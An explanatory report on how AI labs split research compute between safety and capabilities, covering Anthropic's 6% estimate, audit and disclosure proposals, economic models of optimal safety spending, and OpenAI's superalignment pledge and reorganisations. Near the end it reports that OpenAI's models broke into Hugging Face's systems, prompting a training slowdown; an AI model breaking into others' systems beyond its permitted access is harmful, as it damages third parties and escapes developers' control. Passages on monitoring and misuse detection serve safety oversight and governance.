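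Because AI-led research is part of all research, the two figures limit each other. If *a* is AI-led research's share of research compute, and *r* is safety's share of the compute in the remaining research, then:

6% = *a* × 12% + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *a* can't be much more than half. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August. That figure measures work rather than compute, but if *a* were also 26%, *r* would be about 4%. Safety's share of the research Claude led would then have been three times its share of the rest.

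The gap might exist because people still manage most of the large training runs that make models more capable. Or researchers may have found more safety tasks to hand over to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The 12% is a small piece of evidence on that question, but it measures only the compute that goes into research, not the resulting progress. Even in AI-led research, everything other than safety received about seven times as much compute as safety did.

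### What the 6% leaves out

Anthropic describes the estimate as conservative because it counts research that helps both safety and capability as capability research. If a lab gave 6% of its research compute to purely safety work, 10% to mixed work and 84% to purely capability work, Anthropic's rule would put its safety share at 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would raise the share to 11%, and counting all of it as safety would raise it to 16%. The mixed share could easily be large, since it may include much of the training on human feedback.

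The estimate also excludes safeguard classifiers, so the 6% would stay the same if Anthropic doubled or halved the compute it uses to catch misuse.

A single week can't show a trend and may not represent the year. For example, a lab's final training run might take 10% of its research compute for the year, close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, but last only ten weeks. The run would then use about half of the lab's research compute during those weeks. If safety always got the same fraction of what was left, it would have about 3% of research compute during the run and 7% for the rest of the year, or 6% overall. A one-week estimate could therefore be 3% or 7% without any change in the lab's priorities.

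Anthropic expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing. The July week could be a baseline for measuring that shift, but only if the company repeats the measurement the same way and over longer periods.

### When a cheaper method lowers the share

Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so Anthropic warns that the share of compute doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into safety. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception uses very few chips. The share can also fall because researchers become more efficient. If a team with 6% of a lab's research compute learned to run the same experiments with half the compute, and the lab gave the freed compute to capability research, safety's share would drop to 3% even though the lab would learn as much about safety as before.

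Misuse detection is an example of safety work that needs little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Anthropic's system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

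A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation, which might be 10,000 tokens long. Claude has already processed it, and the results are still in the chips' memory, so self-assessment adds only the instruction and a few words of output, perhaps 100 tokens. The saving in compute would be proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens if the separate classifier were a much smaller model than Claude.

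When Zhang and colleagues set the self-assessment method to raise false alarms on 1% of conversations, it caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer, so total compute for safeguards hasn't necessarily fallen. If a lab did replace a classifier that uses more compute with self-assessment, it would miss some harmful conversations, but detection would fall by a much smaller proportion than compute.

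### Checking how a lab sorted its work

An outsider who wanted to check the 6% would need Anthropic's definitions of its categories and a way to rerun its classification on random samples of the work, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean-language summary. Accuracy matters a lot here because the safety share is small. If safety's true share were 6%, and a classifier mislabelled 10% of safety work as capability and 3% of capability work as safety, the lab would measure:

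6% × 0.90 + 94% × 0.03 ≈ 8.2%

The classifier would be right about 97% of the compute, but it would overstate safety's share by more than a third.

The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If evaluators drew 1,000 jobs at random, in proportion to the compute each one used, and classified them all correctly, the 95% margin of error on a 6% share would be about 1.5 percentage points. Disagreement about how to classify mixed work could easily change the result by more than that.

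Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in its proposed measurements, and their criticism could improve the method. It has also promised to admit outside evaluators, whose role is meant to include monitoring figures like these. Only those evaluators could confirm the numbers, and comparing Anthropic with other labs would also require a common method.

### What counts as a capabilities activity

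In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that restrict the compute companies use to improve AI. They wanted it to meet three requirements:

1. Substantially restricting compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
2. This should still be true if companies adjust or reframe their work to keep it out of the category.
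3. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep their access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition leaves out many kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If those two categories prove too hard to judge, they suggest counting one or both as capabilities activities.

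They would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Suppose a government wanted a lab to cut capability research from 60% of its compute to 30%. If the definition wrongly included harmless work that took up 10%, and the lab kept doing that work, it would have to cut real capability research to 20%, slowing AI progress more than the government intended. If the definition instead missed capability work that took up 10%, the lab could still spend 40% on capability research, and the rule would achieve only two-thirds of the planned cut. The lab would also have a reason to expand whatever the definition had missed.

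Westover and Sheffield worry much less about activities that use very little compute, because misclassifying them barely changes the total. This keeps the definition manageable, since auditors can concentrate on the largest jobs without settling every argument about a small experiment.

The approach works well for limiting capability research, but less well for judging how much a lab does for safety. Chain-of-thought monitoring and training on human feedback, Pachocki's examples of intertwined progress, would probably count at least partly as capabilities. If outsiders ranked labs by the research that didn't count as capabilities, a lab would look better for funding narrow safety projects than for funding more useful research that also improved its models. Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition, including this one, to track each activity's true effect.

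### Publishing and auditing the split

Larsen and Dean propose that labs regularly publish how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. They call these reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Producing one takes four steps:

1. Logging. The lab records all the compute it uses in a database. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip and the kind of work, along with details such as the user, the model, the code or the data. The records also link related jobs, for example a coding agent and the experiments it started.
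2. Classification. The lab converts hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses both AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, chips that were out of service and new ones not yet in use.
3. Publication. The lab publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to appear.
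4. Outside audit. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

As in Anthropic's estimate, work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work. The authors say they can't define capability work precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as labs can't greatly improve capabilities with their non-capability compute.

Converting chips to a common unit can change the safety share considerably. If safety researchers used 10% of a lab's chip-hours, but their chips were half as fast as everyone else's, they would be using only about 5% of its computing power. Reporting raw chip-hours would make safety's share look almost twice as large as it was.

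The random sample would give readers a reasonable chance of noticing large mistakes. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capability work was really capability research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45% for a single disclosure, but nearly 100% over six months of fortnightly disclosures. A reader would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

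Larsen and Dean want labs to publish the disclosures where false reporting would have significant consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this to lead to more internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

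According to Larsen and Dean, the basic process wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. The 6% figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

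### One allocation, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with an invented disclosure, in which a lab divides its compute like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Non-capability research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

They add the customer use that feeds back into training to capability research, which brings the capability total to 66%. The same disclosure gives several possible safety shares:

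| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Non-capability research | Research compute (64% + 4%) | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, although the lab uses its chips in the same way in every row. Even the lowest may be too high, because besides safety work, non-capability research can include narrow product development, such as building a better interface for an existing model. If half of this research were product work, safety research would take 2% of the lab's compute, or about 3% of its research compute.

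The choice of total also affects how large a change looks. In a second example, Larsen and Dean show the lab after it has moved compute away from capabilities to meet a limit. Capability research now takes 19% of all compute, non-capability research 11%, classifiers 11% and customers 51%. Non-capability research nearly tripled as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, but rose more than sixfold as a share of research compute, from 6% to 37%, because capability research shrank at the same time.

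Classifiers' share of compute also rises from 4% to 11% in that example because the lab serves more customers and so has more conversations to check, not because it checks each one more thoroughly. In both examples, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, similar to the roughly 20% monitoring overhead that OpenAI has reported.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it can't be compared directly with a share of total compute. Gan estimates from the company's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and office work as well as research, so research's own share is uncertain. If that share was between 60% and 73%, and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly 4% of Anthropic's total compute, costing about $320–390 million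 over the half-year. The range excludes classifiers and mixed work.

The 6% error that Larsen and Dean expect would matter much more for estimates of safety research than for estimates of capability research. If it means six percentage points of all compute, capability research in their first example could be from 58% to 70%, and non-capability research from 0% to 10%. If it means 6% of the capability figure, the error could still be about four percentage points, as much as the lab's entire non-capability research. An audit that accurate could confirm that a lab had cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, but not that it had raised safety research from 4% to 5%.

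## How large the safety share should be

Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026. Most published proposals would give it several times that share. Some writers base their figure on other dangerous industries, while economists have tried to calculate how much it is worth paying to avoid a catastrophe.

### The percentages people have proposed

In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The figure is a judgement about priorities, and "ethical use" could include work that narrower counts of safety research leave out.

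OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence. In one of its options for the US government, the AI Futures Project suggests devoting at least 25% of all compute to safety.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that labs give safety 25% of their compute by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The share would keep rising after that. ptd admits that 25% looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that would hold research to less than a fifth of compute, but thinks labs might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause.

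These percentages are shares of different totals. If ptd means 25% of all compute, they come to the following amounts for a lab with the compute budget that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025:

| Source of the figure | Share | Safety compute for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July estimate | 6% of research compute | about $0.25 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues | a third of research compute | about $1.4 billion |
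| AI Futures Project, ptd | 25% of all compute | $1.7 billion |

So a quarter of all compute is more than a third of research compute. Bengio and colleagues' proposal would cost more than the table shows, because a research budget covers researchers' pay as well as compute.

### Where the score of 205 comes from

ptd chose the trigger by asking when AI might do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident. The post puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and the cost of the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Starting from the middle of the range for the hack, the calculation is:

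log₂($700 billion ÷ $4.5 billion) ≈ 7.3 doublings

169 + 7.3 × 5 ≈ 205

The damage estimates don't affect the trigger much. It is 208 if the hack's damage is put at $3 billion and 203 if it is put at $6 billion. The assumed rate of doubling matters far more. The trigger would be 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and 242 if it doubled every 10. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The damage from a hack also depends on how much money the target holds and how well it defends itself, so one attack is a poor starting point for a trend.

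A trigger of 205 also comes late. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything at about 210, only one more doubling. Labs would be moving a quarter of their compute to safety when they had very little time left to learn from the research.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft software

ptd's 25% is the midpoint of 20–30%, a low estimate of the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. One of the post's two sources for this range summarises what vendors of small modular reactors told a European partnership, which is weak evidence about plants that utilities have already built.

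Even a well-established figure for reactors would be hard to apply to AI. Reactors have the same classification problem as AI models. A reactor's main cooling system carries away heat to make electricity and also keeps the fuel from melting, so an accountant could reasonably count either the whole system or only the backup pumps as safety. The totals also aren't comparable, because a plant's capital cost covers everything needed to build it, while ptd's figure for AI covers only compute.

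The more serious difference is that nuclear regulators set a standard rather than a percentage, and the safety share is whatever it costs to meet that standard. A utility that spent 25% on safety but left out the emergency generators wouldn't get a licence.

Aviation works in a similar way. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels based on how bad a failure would be, and it sets objectives by level rather than a share of the budget. Developers have to meet 71 objectives, most of them about verification, if a failure could be catastrophic, 26 if it would have only minor effects, and none if it wouldn't affect safety.

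Companies would test aircraft software even without the standard, so a claim about what aviation spends on safety could count all verification or only the part the standard adds. If a $10 million project includes $4 million of verification, and the company would have done $2.5 million of it anyway, verification makes up 40% of the cost but the standard accounts for only 15%.

Aviation also relies on knowledge that AI developers don't have. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, but nobody can trace "don't deceive the user" to particular weights in a neural network. An aircraft manufacturer mostly pays to apply methods that already work, whereas an AI lab also has to pay for research to find such methods, which may fail. The examples from these industries therefore support matching the standard of evidence to the possible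 harm more than they support any particular percentage for safety.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what Americans already pay to avoid death. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

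He models a country that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. If *s* is the share of GDP it spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what the rest of an average person's life is worth, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million and $56,000 a year, it is about 180. With what Jones considers cautious values for the other two inputs, the calculation is:

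0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So on this rough estimate, a country should spend about 1.8% of GDP. Jones then builds a fuller model in which the risk falls as spending rises. Its baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed.
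- People discount the future by about 1% a year, and future generations count for nothing.

If the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, these assumptions give:

extinction risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × *e*^(−6.9*s*)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8% of GDP, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. That is an enormous amount of money for a third of a percentage point, but the model values every life in the country at $10 million. The answer changes a lot with the size of the risk:

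| Extinction risk without spending | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | about 23% |

Jones reports the two middle results, and the others come from solving his equation for other risks. Spending drops to zero at low risks because even the first dollar would do less good than the consumption it would replace.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for its inputs, and the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). It exceeded 20% in some runs. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, is justified in most cases.

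The weakest input is how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Nobody has measured this, so Jones has to assume it. In the rough calculation, a 1% rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01%. In the fuller model, the same rise cuts the risk by about 0.27% at the best level of spending, which explains most of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8%. If a whole year's GDP could remove only about 15% of the removable risk, instead of half, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

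Growiec and Prettner reached a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. But they assume the spending would remove the danger completely. Their 10% is therefore the most it would be worth paying for full protection, and real safety research offers much less.

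Neither result shows how a lab should divide its compute. Jones's minimum of $310 billion is about 32 times Anthropic's estimated total expenses for 2025, and a country could spend it on many things besides research at AI labs. He suggests that a tax on graphics processors could fund safety research. The models support spending much more on the problem than anyone does now, if the money would reduce the risk.

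### Gan's model of one lab

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a single lab should divide its compute during a dangerous period of rapid progress. He takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model works as follows:

1. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps this split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.
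2. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. Better models also speed up research, which goes ten times as fast by the end for the same compute.
3. In every month there is some chance that people permanently lose control of AI. This is the hazard. Part of it comes from spending time with models at a dangerous level of capability, and part from the advance to a new level. Going more slowly adds to the danger from time but leaves the danger from advancing unchanged.
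4. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−*S*). With 5% of compute, a month of research adds 0.086 to the stock and so cuts all later hazard by about 8%.
5. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). With the starting split, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

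More compute speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting split needs no dedicated compute, because the lab gets it from sources such as studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling the share to 20% speeds up learning by half.

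A regulator then chooses the split that makes a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, and customers can't lose more than a set share of their service. In Gan's main case, that share is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

#### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a lab takes compute for safety work from what it uses to serve customers, they get less service now, but new models still arrive on time. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed up once that research reaches its goal.

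Slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the split Gan uses for the comparison, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days, and removes 25% more hazard than taking the point from customers.

The better source of extra safety compute depends on what share of compute customers would get after the period ends. If that share is above Gan's threshold of 63.5%, delay hurts customers a lot, and the extra safety compute should come from their current share. Below the threshold, it should come from capability research. Customers would get 95% from a lab that could switch all its research chips to them, but might get only 45% from a lab whose research chips were badly suited to serving them.

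Where a lab should get more compute for safety depends on how it divides its compute now. If capability research takes more than 64%, a small cut to it causes so little delay that the compute should always come from there. Gan estimates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But the 73% covers more than capability research, so capability research's share could be below 64%, and the answer would again depend on how much compute customers could use later.

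Whether to take compute from capability research or from customers also depends on how much customers mind losing part of their service. Gan assumes that the service's value rises with the square root of its amount. If the value levelled off more quickly, customers would mind each further loss more, and taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less value in every case. Taking it from customers would sacrifice less if each extra unit of service were worth as much as the last, even when they couldn't use the freed chips. Gan says the square-root assumption is a choice about how to value the service, not an estimate.

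#### Spending early

In Gan's model, doing more of the safety research early reduces the risk further, though by less than the increase in safety compute does. In each of these cases except the first, customers lose the same 11.5% of service and capability research keeps its 50%:

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
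| 25.8% at first, then 5% after three-tenths of the capability gain | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Safety research does more good early in the period because the knowledge protects people for the rest of it. Customers also lose less service then, because the lab starts with fewer chips and weaker models, so a given share of its compute provides less. Switching once from a higher safety share to a lower one achieves nearly all of the gain, and a simple rule is easier to enforce.

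This is the opposite of ptd's plan, in which the safety share rises as models improve. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout the period. Amodei has argued that earlier models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, which suggests that safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the period before spending later could be better. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. A lab that expected danger to continue would have more reason to keep the share high.

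#### An assumed scenario

The fall from 75% to 51% comes from an assumed scenario, as does the fall from 25% to 14% that Gan gets when he starts from a lower risk. The total hazard falls by about half in both cases because the lower-risk version assumes that safety research works equally well. The results therefore give no evidence about whether the true risk is closer to 75% or 25%.

Gan also assumed the productivity of safety research rather than measuring it. He set it so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project's example. In a variant where danger continues after the 18 months, a constant safety share of about 15% leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

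The model still helps show which facts matter. Anyone setting a safety share would need to know how much safety research speeds up with extra compute, how much a cut delays capability research, and how much customers lose. The first is the hardest to estimate.

### What a shift would cost in capability

If the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, a lab that cut its share from 50% to 40% would keep:

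(40 ÷ 50)^0.5 ≈ 0.89

Research would therefore go about 11% more slowly than it would have at the same date and with equally capable models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a slightly different formula:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

He credits it to Ryan Greenblatt, linking to the post that also appeared as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With an exponent of 0.45, the same cut slows research by about 10%. Larger cuts do more damage, though still less than in proportion:

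| Capability research's share of compute | Slowdown with exponent 0.5 | Slowdown with exponent 0.45 | Delay in Gan's 18-month scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 11% | 10% | 1.3 months |
| From 50% to 25% | 29% | 27% | 4.1 months |
| From 50% to 5% | 68% | 65% | 15 months |

The delays use the exponent of 0.5. They are shorter than you might expect from the slowdowns because the lab's total compute keeps growing, so a lab that has fallen behind reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had on schedule. If compute didn't grow, the cut to 40% would delay the end by about 2.1 months instead of 1.3.

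These figures assume that a lab moves only chips to safety. If it also moved a fifth of its capability researchers, Tadepalli's formula would give a slowdown of 20%, because labour and compute would both fall by a fifth. A lab that cares about its competitive position might therefore move only chips, but its safety teams might then have too few people to use the extra chips.

In return for the 11% slowdown, the lab could raise its safety compute from 5% to 15% of the total. Under Gan's assumptions, that would speed up safety learning by about 37%. This looks like a good trade for society if the risk is anywhere near his figures, but it is harder for a lab acting alone to justify. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month by the time the company wants to use it, so a delay of 1.3 months could erase it.

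### Whether safety research could use the compute

Tadepalli writes that compute without researchers "has nothing worth running". He is describing AI research in general, but the point could apply even more strongly to safety, where teams are small. If his formula held for safety research, tripling compute alone would speed up the research by about 64%. To triple the speed, a lab would need to triple both compute and the number of researchers.

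Safety teams are small relative to the sums involved. A quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $2.2 billion, or about $6 million for each of the 373 safety staff that Olson counted across four labs. Capability researchers can use that much money because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas safety researchers can often run experiments on models that already exist.

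Rapid growth makes it harder for safety teams to use a larger share well, although it also lets other work keep growing while the share rises. If a lab's compute quadrupled in a year, as Anthropic's spending has been doing, safety could go from 4% of the total to 25% while the compute for everything else still tripled. But the safety teams would have to find good uses for 25 times as much compute as they had a year earlier.

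Some safety work could use a lot more compute without many more people. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a cost that rises with the amount of activity a lab monitors. If inference of all kinds took half of a lab's compute, monitoring all of it at a 20% overhead would increase the lab's total compute use by 10%. Labs could also run more tests on each model, repeat them under more conditions, and try training methods on larger models to see whether the results hold.

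AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers, since labs could then use compute for labour as well as experiments. A lab could run thousands of agents on problems where results can be scored clearly. Research that experienced people still have to judge is probably limited more by the supply of those people than by the supply of chips.

A lab that had to meet a 25% minimum immediately might fill part of it with experiments from which it learned very little. It would do better to raise the share in steps, moving or hiring researchers at the same time, and to check whether each increase led to better safeguards or more informative tests. The AI Futures Project's suggestion of starting at about 5% fits this approach. The main risk of going slowly is doing too little safety research in the early months, when it is worth the most if Gan is right about timing.

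## What OpenAI has promised and done

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fixed percentage of its compute to safety work but, by most accounts, never delivered it. In August 2026, it slowed some of its training to improve its safeguards, but didn't set a new percentage.

### The pledge of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning and controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the "superalignment" team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of compute.

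The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI bought more. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that valued the pledge at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, which is 5% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 and less than 3% of the $9 billion projected for 2025. So even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledged compute might soon have been a small share of its research compute.

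OpenAI also left the timing open. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. This person described three possible readings. The table gives an example of each, as shares of the compute secured by July 2023:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
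| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

Under the first reading, alignment gets four times as much compute in total as under either of the others. Under the last, OpenAI could give alignment very little compute for three years and still say it was on schedule.

### What the superalignment team received

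Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received far less through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

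Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of that compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1–2% counts hours of chip time, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was even lower. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

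OpenAI has some defenses against these accounts. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the 1–2% is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since July 2023. The pledge also covered alignment work by other teams, since OpenAI had written that it expected many of them to contribute. Under the third reading, most of the compute wasn't due until the year starting in July 2026. But OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, and it disbanded the main team for this research after about ten months, when it would have had good reason to keep the team if it meant to deliver most of the compute later.

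### How the team ended

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised to "keep elevating our safety work" and to emphasize testing models under development more than theories about future ones.

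Goldman (2024) wrote that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that the company wanted to avoid keeping these researchers apart from everyone else, though he thought critics were right to be sceptical. Alignment researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people who train the models, but they lose a separate budget that they could defend and outsiders could ask about.

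More safety staff left that summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the people working on AGI safety had left by August. The estimate doesn't account for people OpenAI hired or moved into the same work.

### Reorganisations in 2026

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. The report is weak evidence about safety's share of OpenAI's effort, because long-term research includes both capabilities and safety work, and the two may have lost resources in equal proportion. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

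In April, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reported. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this statement included no amount, deadline or team.

The most disputed change came at the end of July, when OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the *Financial Times* reported in August. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to a summary of the report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

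OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report. Both agree that different people handle different risks, and mainly disagree about whether those people still form a team.

The answer could matter for assessing models. Suppose one group finds that a model can break into computers, and another finds that it can improve its own code. Somebody, either Jain or staff working for her, has to consider both results together, because a model that can do both may be more dangerous than either test suggests. Neither account gives the number of people or chips before and after the reorganisation, so it can't show whether the share devoted to safety rose or fell.

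### The slowdown in August

OpenAI's 2026 slowdown began after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it also followed from an earlier promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of danger, even if the company has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

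On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and would develop Astra more slowly until the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave more details of the slowdown:

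- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In the meantime, it was using smaller training runs to check its safeguards and collect evidence about how the models behaved.
- Many Astra training jobs and evaluations were also on hold until they met the new security standard. Safety and alignment work would move to the new secure systems first.

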